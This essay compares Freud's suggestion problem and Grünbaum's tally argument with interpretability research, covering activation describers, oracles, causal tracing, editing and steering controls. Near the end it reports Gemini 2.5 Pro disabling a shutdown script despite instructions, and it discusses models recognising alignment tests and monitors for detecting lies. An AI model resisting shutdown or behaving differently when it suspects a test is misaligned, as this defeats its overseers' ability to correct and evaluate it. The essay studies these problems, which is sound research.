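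In the *Introductory Lectures*, Freud himself raised the objection that influencing patients helps to treat them but makes what the analyst learns from them less trustworthy. Azcona quotes Freud as saying that the objection is mistaken but that nobody can dismiss it as irrational. Freud answered that only true interpretations lead to lasting cures, a claim Grünbaum later named the tally argument.

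By the middle of the twentieth century there were several schools of psychoanalysis to compare, and in 1962 Judd Marmor observed that patients in each seemed to bring up the kind of material that confirmed their analyst's theory, so every theory tended to validate itself. An Adlerian's patients would talk about inferiority, and a Freudian's about their fathers. Experiments on verbal conditioning had made this easier to believe by showing that an interviewer can unintentionally change what people talk about.

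Azcona has two replies to Marmor. The first is that Marmor relied on little more than common sense and an impression of what analysts say about their sessions. The second, which comes from the philosopher Michael Lacewing, is that selective attention would produce the same pattern. Perhaps all the patients talk about everything, and each analyst notices only what the theory has a name for. Both replies are fair, but the second hardly helps the analysts, because it means the bias is in what they notice rather than in what their patients say. To find out which is biased, someone would have to give recordings from several schools to readers who don't know which school each came from.

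Meehl (1994), in *Subjectivity in Psychoanalytic Inference*, first published in 1983, called the problem the "Achensee question" and noted its "nagging persistence" in the subtitle. *The science of psychoanalysis* still lists suggestion as the first and most famous objection to clinical data, and reasonably holds that, to answer it, a method must be able to correct for the biases it introduces while producing its data.

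Azcona thinks that psychoanalysis can meet this standard and that Grünbaum was wrong to dismiss all clinical data as contaminated. People influence one another whenever they talk, so influence alone can't discredit the data. The objection has to depend on how much influence there is and whether it affects the thing under study. That seems right, but analysts have no good way to measure the amount of influence, whereas researchers who study neural networks often do.

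### Where expectations get into an explanation of a network

A network with fixed weights produces the same activations on the same input, regardless of what the researcher hopes to find. But researchers choose the inputs and make several other choices in developing an explanation.

To find the parts of a network that matter for a task, researchers often use activation patching, which means running the network on two prompts that differ in one respect and copying activations from one run into the other. A much-studied prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a good model continues with "Mary". If the second prompt uses two new names, the comparison picks out the parts that carry names. If the second prompt keeps the names but has Mary do the giving, the comparison picks out the parts that track who appears twice. The comparison leaves out whatever the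 two prompts share. Both describe someone giving something, so it can't show whether giving matters. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an automated research agent that did test this, using a sentence in which Sarah talks to Michael instead of giving him something.

A probe's labels restrict the possible answers more openly. Someone who trains a probe on prompts labeled "test" and "ordinary" gets a classifier that assigns every input to one of those two categories, including recipes. The classifier may be accurate because tests are usually more formal. Its output can't show that formality was the better description, because formality wasn't one of the labels.

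A human or model labeller's conclusions depend on the examples used. An earlier team had studied one attention head in the small model Pythia-160M on sentences like the one about Mary and John, and described it as a head that attends to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of varied text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. That might still be a higher share than for most heads, so the old label has some basis. But it described the head's behaviour on one kind of sentence, and readers would naturally have assumed it applied to text in general.

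The last way an investigator's framing can shape the evidence, through the questions asked, is the closest to Freud's practice. Researchers now train language models to describe other models' activations, often by answering questions about them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) includes an experiment on a model built to have the property under study. The researchers gave a describer one of this model's activations and asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. Describers may favour whichever option they read last, so the researchers asked in both orders and averaged the results. This sensible precaution addresses the effect of order, but both versions of the question still assume that the model has a belief on the subject.

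### Describers that hardly need the activations

When a describer gives a correct answer about an activation, the answer may come from the activation itself. Or the describer may have worked out the input text and answered from general knowledge, as anyone with the text could have done. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) set out to distinguish these two cases. They define privileged information as information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it.

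The researchers tested two methods, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Patchscopes takes one activation from the target model, inserts it into a second model while that model processes a question or an unfinished sentence, and treats the continuation as the description. It needs no extra training if the two models are the same. LIT trains the second model on questions and answers about activations and gives it the activations for every token of the input. The test questions came from earlier research and covered six relations, including a country's currency, an athlete's sport and a star's constellation. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it appeared in the first 20 tokens. The rule was more lenient for Patchscopes, which produces one output for each layer of the second model, because a correct answer in any of those outputs counted.

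In the first control, the same model received the input text and the question, but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and describer, LIT averaged 0.64, Patchscopes 0.38 and the model without activations 0.64. With Ministral 8B, the scores were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68. Researchers had used these questions to show that describers can read a model's internals, but a model could answer them just as well without access to those internals.

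The second control tested whether the input text could be recovered from the activations. Li and colleagues trained another model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild the input from the activations, then had an ordinary model answer from the rebuilt text alone. When the rebuilding model had the activations for all the tokens, the answers were about as good as LIT's on most of the six relations. On currencies, for example, LIT scored 0.79 and the ordinary model 0.82. LIT did better on athletes' sports, scoring 0.84 to the ordinary model's 0.76. A describer could therefore succeed by recovering the text, without using any information about what the target model did with it.

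But neither control proves that describers work this way. Proving it requires a target that contains information the describer lacks. Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, including a country, a favourite food and a favourite sport, and trained the target on their biographies. In the first version, the attributes matched the names, as they might in life. In the second, they shuffled the attributes so that a name no longer gave any clue to them. In the third, they made up both the names and the attributes. After checking that the target had learnt the made-up facts, they asked the describers about them, and later repeated the test with a describer that had also been trained on the made-up world.

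| Who had learnt the facts | LIT, range over six attributes | Patchscopes, range over six attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Target only; attributes fit the names | 0.01–0.72 | 0.00–0.42 |
| Target only; attributes shuffled | 0.00–0.08 | 0.00–0.27 |
| Target only; everything made up | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both; everything made up | 0.15–0.33 | 0.18–0.47 |
| Describer only; everything made up | 0.12–0.45 | 0.24–0.50 |

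LIT's best score, 0.72, was for country of origin, which is easy to guess from a name. That score fell to 0.03 when the attributes were shuffled. In that condition the describer scored higher against the original answers than against the shuffled ones, so it was giving the stereotype for the name and missing what the target had learnt.

The last row is the most damaging because the target had no information about these people, yet the describer still reported facts about them. This is the error Fliess accused Freud of making. Li and colleagues say that a faithful describer should have scored zero, which is slightly too strict. The made-up world in the last two rows had at most ten values for each attribute, so a describer that had the list of values would get some right by guessing, and Patchscopes had many guesses. But a describer that read only the target's activations wouldn't have had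 the list.

Li and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the target's activations, and it scored between 0.18 and 0.38, about the same as LIT in the fourth row. A probe is too simple to contain knowledge of the world, so its successes are more likely to come from the activations. But it can only choose among labels that the researchers supply.

These models had eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and nearly all the tasks were questions with short factual answers. The activations were also of some use to the describers. When Ministral had to describe Llama's activations, LIT's scores dropped to 0.20 or less, which suggests that a describer needs activations it can read, if only to find out what the text was about.

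### Questions put to an oracle

The most widely used successor is the activation oracle, a copy of the target model that researchers train to answer any question about an activation. Its developers also ran into the problem of missing baselines. In an informal trial in *Activation Oracles* (2025), they had a model describe the film *Her*, found three false statements among fourteen details, and asked the oracle whether the model was confident in what it had written. The oracle flagged three statements, two of them correctly. Asking the model follow-up questions about its own accuracy worked about as well. From this single example, they concluded only that reading activations had no clear advantage there.

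Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that many oracles answer "No" to yes-or-no questions almost regardless of the question. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Yet it favoured "No" less strongly when the correct answer was "Yes", and a score based on the strength of that tendency was 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The oracle had therefore picked up information that did not show in its yes-or-no answers, and small changes in a question's wording affected those answers considerably.

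Bauer and colleagues changed the training so that the describer couldn't succeed by using the text alone. They had another language model split a target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second half that would be hard to answer from the words of the first half but might be answerable from its activations. Describers trained on these questions gave more specific answers. At first they also made more false claims, probably because specific answers are easier to get wrong than vague ones. The full set of improvements eventually reduced the false claims.

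Some evidence suggests that oracles do more than repeat the prompt. Bauer and colleagues asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. With the activations for the last 50 tokens, the original oracle averaged 2.10 out of 5, outperforming a model that had the full text but no activations. With only the last activation, it scored 1.26. A "No" from an oracle is weaker evidence than a "Yes", because *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts.

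*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether three kinds of tool for reading activations, including oracles, helped an AI agent predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. None of them improved its predictions. All three had helped in earlier contests where researchers had deliberately trained a model to have something to find, so those contests may have made the tools look better than they are on behaviour that nobody deliberately trained in.

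### An agent that has read the paper

Automated research agents raise another form of this problem, because an agent may have already learned the published answer. Haklay and colleagues gave their agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, six circuits that human researchers had already explained. For each component, the agent proposed several hypotheses, then tested and revised them, making about 14 experimental calls on average. GPT-5 then judged how well its descriptions matched the human ones. The agent did fairly well, as did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one go.

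Then the researchers asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without running any experiments, and it listed the attention heads by number with their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. This was not obvious from the agent's work, which never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and didn't perfectly reproduce the published answer. For some less famous circuits, Claude could guess a plausible account from the task alone.

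Haklay and colleagues tested whether the experiments mattered by mixing each result with a scrambled copy of itself and raising the scrambled share in steps. An agent that relied only on memory should have stayed just as accurate. Accuracy fell sharply once the scrambled share passed 70%, so memory can't be the whole explanation. Below that level accuracy hardly fell, either because the agent was relying on memory or because it could still detect the true pattern despite the noise. This control can't distinguish between the two.

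They also tried a check that doesn't rely on published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. They used the size of the change as a distance and scored each grouping of heads by how close its members were. Random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18 on average, the human experts' groupings between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's averages were mostly near zero. The agent found some real structure, though less than the experts did. This check can show that two heads belong together, but a person still has to interpret what they do.

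### Chatbots on the couch

One research group put chatbots through something like therapy. The researchers interpreted the models' behaviour (what they wrote) but didn't explain a mechanism, and a model's story about its training isn't evidence of a working part inside it. The exercise is useful here because it shows the effect of suggestion with very few of the usual complications.

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) told ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that they were therapy clients and that the researchers were their therapists. The researchers asked questions from a list intended for human clients, about early years, unresolved conflicts and fears, and kept up a reassuring tone ("You can fully trust me as your therapist"). Afterwards they gave the models psychological questionnaires. Grok and Gemini produced sad and rather elaborate autobiographies. Gemini compared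 its training with human feedback to having strict parents and called testers' attempts to trick it a betrayal.

The scores depended heavily on how the researchers gave the questionnaires, so they are better understood as reactions to a situation than as measures of a lasting trait. On a standard worry scale that runs from 16 to 80, ChatGPT in its extended-thinking mode scored 80 when the items came one at a time and 16 when they all came in a single message. In single messages, ChatGPT and Grok often recognised the questionnaire and gave the healthiest possible answers. Gemini sometimes scored higher when it saw all the items together. For health anxiety, it scored 9 out of 54 item by item and 43 with the whole questionnaire. Scores also varied between versions of the same model. With the same procedure, one version of Gemini scored the maximum of 72 for trauma-related shame and a faster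 version scored 1.

Khadangi and colleagues argue that the models' answers are more than role-play, though they don't claim that the models suffer. They say that nobody told Gemini it was traumatised or that its training was abuse, and that the models supplied those themes themselves. The same few memories recurred across dozens of questions, and the themes matched the questionnaire scores. The models also differed from one another. Claude refused to be a client, turned the conversation to the researchers' wellbeing, and declined to answer the questionnaires as if they described an inner life.

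It is true in a narrow sense that nobody planted the story, but Freud's followers would give the same defence. Suggestion doesn't require anyone to supply the story. A therapist who asks about unresolved conflicts has already implied that there are some, and the models had been trained on many accounts of therapy in which the client reveals a troubled past. Khadangi and colleagues concede that a model would be expected to produce such a script. The match with the questionnaires is also weak support, since the models answered them in the same client role. Claude's refusal and the differences between models are some evidence against suggestion, because they show that the questions alone don't determine the answers. But people also differ in how suggestible they are, so suggestion could still explain the results. A better control would have put the same questions to the same models in another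 setting, such as a job interview or a conversation with an admiring biographer, to see whether they still described trauma.

### Remedies and how far they go

The obvious remedy is blinding, where the person or model judging the evidence doesn't know which answer the researcher hopes for. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) applied it to Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which learn to describe activations by turning them into English and back again. One judge answered questions about the original text after seeing only the description, while another checked each claim in the description against the text. The researchers also compared each description with the description of a nearly identical text. If the original was "Alice lent Bob a book", the other might be "Bob lent Alice a book", and a description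 that mentioned only the lending of a book received no credit.

In blind tests, judges working from the descriptions identified properties of the text correctly about 79% to 86% of the time, so the descriptions were informative. But in all four of the describers that Anthropic had released, more than 75% of the claims were contradicted or unsupported by the text. For a passage about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave the name Kristopher Ellis. Without blind judging, a friendly reader could easily have missed these two findings or merged them. Some of the unsupported claims could still be true of the model's computation, which judges cannot see in the text. In new training runs, false claims increased as the describers got better at reconstructing activations, although a modified training method reduced this increase. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating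 and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced the number of false claims, and found that long training can make a describer worse at some auditing tasks.

But blinding only protects the step that is blind. A labeller who knows nothing of the hypothesis still reads examples that someone else picked, and a language model may recognise the experiment, as ChatGPT recognised its questionnaires. Azcona recommends a similar safeguard for analysts, checking whether several of them reach the same interpretation independently. In 1956, eight senior analysts in Chicago began trying this with shared case material, but they gave up after three years without resolving their differences. Agreement would have been hard to interpret anyway if they had all trained in the same school. Agreement among repeated answers from one oracle is hard to interpret for the same reason. Bauer and colleagues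 kept only the answers on which at least eight samples in ten agreed, which raised accuracy at naming a secret word from 47% to 94% but discarded four-fifths of the cases. This filter removes random mistakes but not those the oracle makes every time.

Another remedy is to ask about something false and check whether the method affirms it. Li and colleagues did this by asking about people the target model had no information about. A describer that answers "No" to every question would also pass this test, so each false question needs to be paired with a true one.

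*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests whether falsehoods planted during training persist. These autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words, first learn to imitate Claude's guesses about what the model might be thinking. The researchers added a sentence to every guess saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and further training to reconstruct activations removed it from the descriptions within 100 steps. When they had Claude work a love of Carthage into its guesses, that nearly disappeared too. These results are reassuring because they show that further training can remove an irrelevant idea introduced by the investigator.

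Then they had Claude make its guesses false. The resulting describer recovered 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for a normally trained one, but only 0.7% of its claims were true of the text, compared with 7.6%. One likely reason recovery stayed high is that Claude still quoted the last word of the text correctly while inventing everything else, and the last word carries much of the information used to rebuild the activation. The experiment used a small model and little data, and the describer that Anthropic built for Claude Opus 4.6 does much better, with about 64% of its claims about themes true. Still, training to rebuild the activation removed useless content without removing false claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found the same weakness by altering the descriptions. Falsifying one claim in a description moved the rebuilt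 activation only 0.06 degrees further from the true one, while substituting the description of a different activation moved it 23.86 degrees.

The third remedy is to keep the hypothesis from the describer altogether. Natural language autoencoders come close to this, because they are not given a question to answer. Their descriptions still depend heavily on the guesses they start with. Šekrst and Geld note that those guesses, together with a penalty for drifting from their style, keep the descriptions in readable English, because the rebuilding would work just as well with gibberish. The hypothesis can also influence the result when someone has to decide what a description means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested when it didn't say so. The describer was not given this question, but a grading model had to decide which descriptions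 counted as suspicion and which merely mentioned an exam format. The researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97%. They also ran the same procedure on ordinary use, where it flagged 2 of 50 coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

Another of their cases depends less on anyone's grading. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and sometimes before anything in the message hinted at it, as though the model had concluded that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers guessed that some training examples had paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, then searched the training data and found such examples. Leading questions could not have created them.

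## Whether practical success confirms an interpretation

Freud answered the charge of suggestion by arguing that only true interpretations lead to lasting cures, a defense that didn't require blind judges or second opinions. In a passage of the *Introductory Lectures* that Von Eckardt quotes, he grants that a doctor can easily win a patient over to a theory, as a teacher wins over a pupil. But he says this changes only what the patient thinks, not the illness. In his view, patients overcome their conflicts only if the doctor's ideas "tally with what is real" in them, and wrong guesses drop out as the treatment goes on.

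People who study neural networks often reason similarly. When they change a part they have identified and the model behaves as they wanted, they conclude that they were right about what the part does.

### The tally argument

Grünbaum reconstructed Freud's reply as an argument about a single patient:

1. Only psychoanalysis can give patients correct insight into the unconscious causes of their neurosis.
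2. Nobody gets over a neurosis without correct insight into its causes.
3. This patient went through analysis and got over the neurosis.
4. Therefore the interpretations the analyst gave this patient were correct.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that insight is necessary for a cure, which implies that a cured patient must have had insight. The claim that only psychoanalysis provides insight rules out the possibility that the patient got it elsewhere, such as from a novel, while the analyst's interpretations were all wrong. Grünbaum considered the argument valid and rather brilliant but thought its premises were false.

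Some people recover from neuroses without treatment, as Freud conceded. In 1952 the psychologist Hans Eysenck argued that analysts could claim credit only if they beat a recovery rate of about two thirds. He later accepted that the rate differs between disorders, so each study needs its own untreated patients with the same diagnosis. A defender could say that people who recover without treatment must have reached the insight by themselves, but then psychoanalysis isn't the only way to get it. The same dilemma arises with behaviour therapy, which tries to change what patients do without looking for hidden causes. In the studies Grünbaum relied on, mostly from the 1970s, many kinds of therapy did better than no treatment, and behaviour therapy did at least as well as the others.

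Even if analysis did beat both no treatment and its rivals, the insight might not be what helped. Grünbaum separated the ingredients that a theory credits with the cure from incidental ones, such as an hour of someone's full attention. He called a treatment an inadvertent placebo if none of the credited ingredients helps with the disorder but the doctor and the patient both believe they do. Such a treatment can still work very well through its incidental ingredients.

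Freud saw early that suggestion might explain his patients' improvement. In the 1890s he and the physician Josef Breuer reported that each symptom of hysteria vanished when the patient recovered the memory behind it, and they argued that suggestion would have removed all the symptoms at once. Grünbaum replied that the doctor had concentrated on one symptom at a time, so the patient would have expected that one to go. More damagingly, Freud later noticed that even his best results could disappear when he and the patient fell out, and that they came back when they made up.

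The patient's own account of the cure can't settle the matter either. Grünbaum cites 1977 work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that people asked what had influenced them mostly rely on their culture's theories, even when they feel they are looking inward. A patient who has spent years in analysis can rely on psychoanalytic theory in the same way.

### What a small difference is worth

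Suppose 60% of patients recover when the analyst gives them an interpretation, and 55% recover when they get the same number of sessions without one. If the interpretation never stops anyone from recovering, about 55 of every 60 patients who recovered with it would have recovered anyway. The odds are therefore about eleven to one against any particular recovery being due to the interpretation. A trial would need roughly 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

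Even then, the five points might come from having a convincing explanation, whether or not it is the right one. To test this, the trial would need a group in which the analyst gives each patient an interpretation he wrote for someone else and presents it just as confidently.

| What the patient receives | Recovery (invented figures) | What the gain over the previous row measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | |
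| Sessions without an interpretation | 55% | Time, attention and hope |
| Sessions with someone else's interpretation | 59% | Having a convincing explanation |
| Sessions with the patient's own interpretation | 60% | Having the right explanation, supposing it is right |

With these figures, a recovery has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 ÷ 0.59, or about 1.02, in favour of the interpretation. Someone who was 20% confident in it before the patient recovered should now be 20.3% confident. If a wrong interpretation did no good, the ratio would be 0.60 ÷ 0.55, or 1.09, and confidence would rise to about 21%. Freud's argument depends entirely on his premise that nobody recovers with a wrong interpretation, which makes the denominator zero, so that one cure would prove the interpretation correct.

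### Did Freud make the argument?

Several philosophers have objected that Grünbaum refuted a view Freud never held. Richardson (1990), in *The “Tally Argument” and the Validation of Psychoanalysis*, argues that nothing in Freud's position commits him to so extreme a premise, and that Grünbaum gets the history wrong. Derksen (1992), in *Does the Tally Argument Make Freud a Sophisticated Methodologist?*, says that Freud used the tally argument as one of many replies and didn't give it special importance. Derksen also criticizes the argument because a modern evangelist could use it equally well.

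Both may be right about Freud, but neither objection makes a cure better evidence for an interpretation. If Freud held only that insight often helps, he avoids Grünbaum's counterexamples. But the chance of a cure without correct insight is then some ordinary percentage rather than zero, and how strongly a cure supports the interpretation depends on the cure rates in comparison groups.

Greenwood (1996), in *Freud's ‘Tally’ Argument, Placebo Control Treatments, and the Evaluation of Psychotherapy*, reads Freud as making a risky claim about what follows if insight explains the cures, but adds that Freud never showed that these consequences hold. Greenwood wants to preserve the distinction between testing whether a therapy works and testing an explanation of why it works, because the two need different comparisons. He thinks there is good evidence that psychoanalysis works but no good evidence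 for the psychoanalytic explanation of why. Grünbaum (1996), in *Empirical Evaluations of Theoretical Explanations of Psychotherapeutic Efficacy*, rejects Greenwood's reading of Freud but largely agrees about the distinction, replying that researchers on therapy already draw it routinely.

Only some later defenders try to rescue the inference itself. They return to the hysteria cases and argue that suggestion explains them badly, because the memories were coherent, full of odd details, and accurate whenever anyone could check them. They conclude that repression is the best explanation left once suggestion and the other rivals are ruled out. This is a better argument than the one Grünbaum attributed to Freud, since it compares explanations and doesn't assume that no patient recovers without a correct interpretation. Its weak point is the step from a true memory to a cause. A patient can correctly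 remember a frightening night at a sickbed, and feel better for having talked about it, even if the forgotten memory never caused the symptom.

### Editing a fact where the model doesn't keep it

The argument about networks depends on a similar unstated premise, that the change would have worked only if the researchers had found the right part, and for a long time few people checked whether that premise was true.

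The best-known test of whether practical success confirms an interpretation involves editing facts in a language model. Causal tracing is a method for finding where a model carries a fact, such as the location of the Space Needle. Researchers add noise to the name, which in one example cuts the probability of the correct answer from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restore the original activations a few layers at a time to see which layers bring the answer back. The team that introduced this method in 2022 also built ROME, an editing method that changes the weights in one layer so that the model outputs a new claim, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They chose the layer from averaged tracing results, and the edits worked very well.

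Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether editing success was related to the tracing results, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. Many of the facts traced to layers well outside the range that people usually edited. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit at layer 6 should work best on the facts that trace to layer 6. The correlation there was −0.13, slightly opposite to the prediction, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

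These percentages are less dramatic than they look, because ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little failure for tracing to predict. The 94.7% probably reflects mainly the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or reinforcing it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. The relationship was strongest, though still weak, when the edit used the same noisy input as the tracing.

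None of this refutes causal tracing. Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where information travels as the model runs, which may not be the best place to edit, because an edit at one layer can override what the model has gathered at others. In Grünbaum's terms, the edit was a treatment that worked, but choosing the layer by tracing, an ingredient that was supposed to explain its success, seems to have contributed little.

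Later results are mixed. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the layer to which a fact is traced can depend on the wording. The fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris was traced to layer 16 with one phrasing, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. These are only a few examples, but they make it doubtful that a model stores a fact in a single layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit (a correlation of 0.98). In Dream, the correlation was 0.33 because editing worked across a much wider range of layers. Both correlations compare whole layers, not individual facts, so the high one doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues.

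The most encouraging result comes from *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), in which researchers chose individual neurons to edit. Their edits were better than those made with methods based on causal tracing, which tended to disturb similar but unrelated facts. Locating memories more precisely may well be more useful for editing, but editing fewer neurons could also do less damage regardless of how accurately the memories were located.

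### Any sixteen heads will do

An experiment on truthfulness shows more clearly that the hidden premise fails. An earlier team had trained a probe on each of a model's 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones. They chose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and pushed those heads' activations towards the "true" side. The model then gave more truthful answers.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated this with a control. Sixteen times, they drew 16 heads at random and computed a push for them in the same way. The chosen heads did far better than the random ones (p ≈ 0.00000002), and many researchers would have stopped testing there.

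But the comparison was unfair because the pushes came from the same statistics that had ranked the heads, so a head with a poor probe also got a poor push. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads by training a small adjustment on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. At the chosen heads, the best edit worked about as well as the same training did when it wasn't restricted to particular heads. It often worked as well at the random heads. They then tested 24 randomly drawn heads one at a time and found five where editing that head alone was as effective, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

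An edit trained on truthful answers may itself supply the truthfulness, in which case it will work at almost any head with enough influence on the output. The chosen heads could still have some special role in the unedited model, and they did have a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. But the experiment refutes the premise that the edit would work only in the right place. This weakens the argument from editing much as spontaneous recovery weakened Freud's argument from cures.

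### Placebos for steering

Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs, to make some behaviour more or less common. Any large enough push may change what a model writes, so the obvious placebo is a push in a random direction, which must be the same size as the real one. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) matches the two sizes at every position in the text.

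The placebo often does very little. *Angular Steering* (2025) controls how readily models refuse requests by rotating their activations within a plane. When the researchers instead used a plane made of two random directions, five of the six models showed almost no effect.

Steering a model in a random direction can also change its output quite a lot. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a probe to find a direction for events labelled "social", then steered a model's output towards or away from such events. At one strength, a random direction, used as a placebo, made these events 6.6 percentage points less common. Compared with this placebo, steering towards social events raised their share by 23.7 points and steering away lowered it by 17.8, so the chosen direction clearly mattered. Without the placebo, steering away would have appeared to lower the share by 24.4 points, although the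 random direction accounts for more than a quarter of that drop. Steering towards social events would have appeared to raise it by only 17.1 points. The paper used only one random direction and warns that others might behave differently.

Passing this test shows that the direction does something an arbitrary push of the same size doesn't. This is only limited support for the label, because the activations have thousands of dimensions, and a random direction is likely to be almost unrelated to anything the model represents. A direction for dialogue, or for scenes with several characters, might also have raised the share of social events. A fair test of the label would compare the direction with alternatives like these as well as with a random one, much as a trial can compare a therapy with a rival therapy as well as a placebo.

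### Usefulness as the standard

One can accept all this and still think that researchers should aim at practical success. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of 2025, makes the best case for doing so. In it, the company's mechanistic interpretability team gives up complete reverse-engineering as its goal and now judges its work mainly by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a safety problem expected in future ones.

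The leading example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had behaved badly in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it often recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda stresses that this simple steering beat more complex methods.

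Those more complex methods included sparse autoencoders, on which the DeepMind team had spent much of 2024. The team had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a given error meant for understanding the model. The team learned more from practical comparisons. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Using autoencoders to make models forget things also gave poor results. Autoencoders were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal, but the team decided that this didn't justify the amount of work going into them.

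The pragmatic standard worked here. The team compared a resource-intensive method with a less demanding one in a test that the first could fail, and the first performed worse. This is the kind of trial Eysenck wanted for psychoanalysis. It answers the first of Greenwood's two questions, whether the method works, but leaves the second mostly open, because a feature's label can be accurate even if a plain probe makes a better classifier.

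Another of the team's examples shows how easily an answer to the first question can be mistaken for an answer to the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even after users had asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They added a line saying that shutdown took absolute priority, and after that it always complied. The change fixed the problem in that setting, and the result fits their explanation, but it would also fit a model that is somewhat reluctant to stop and gives way to a firmer order. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to make the priorities equally clear in a mild tone, or repeat the order forcefully without clarifying the priorities.

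*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that judging work by proxy tasks will select for methods that beat the baseline, at the expense of understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges some of this danger, noting that a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark and miss real deception. It also allows proxy tasks that test understanding, in which researchers derive a surprising prediction from their explanation and check it. With tasks of this kind, the approach is compatible with caring whether an explanation is true. But a team under pressure to show results will probably find it easier to report that a fix worked than to run such a test.

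How much it matters whether an interpretation is true depends on how it will be used. A company can edit whichever attention heads give the best results if it only wants more truthful answers to questions much like the ones it has tested. But if it wants to catch its model lying by watching 16 heads, it needs to be right about those heads. Wang and Veitch point out that changes in unrelated places can alter how truthful the model is, so it could start giving false answers while the 16 heads looked normal.

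## Explanations that can be adjusted to fit any result

Suppose a company monitors 16 attention heads for signs of lying, and the heads look normal while the model tells a user something false. The researchers could conclude that they were wrong about the heads. Or they could say that the answer wasn't really a lie, that the prompt was too odd to count, or that a different head was responsible this time. Any of these might be true, but researchers who always have such a reply ready will never find out that they were wrong about the heads.

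Interpretive flexibility is the freedom to adjust an explanation, or how one applies it, to fit whatever happened. A researcher who responds to a failed prediction by saying that the model's answer wasn't really a lie is using a flexible concept, because nobody had settled what counts as lying. Leaving out an odd prompt is a flexible choice of data, and the choice of how to analyse the data can be flexible too. A researcher who blames another attention head is rescuing the hypothesis by rejecting an auxiliary assumption, in this case that no other head can do the same job. Every prediction depends on assumptions like this, and a researcher can blame any of them when the prediction fails. Popper's complaint about Adler was mostly about flexible concepts, but a researcher with precise concepts can still pick the data or rescue the hypothesis.

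### What a patient's "no" is worth

In *Constructions in Analysis*, Freud (1937) answers a well-known scientist who had accused analysts of playing "Heads I win, tails you lose". The scientist's complaint was that analysts took a patient's agreement as a sign that an interpretation was right, and treated disagreement as resistance, which they also took as a sign that it was right. The paper is mainly about what Freud calls constructions, which are accounts of a forgotten part of the patient's childhood, such as how he felt when a new baby took his mother's attention.

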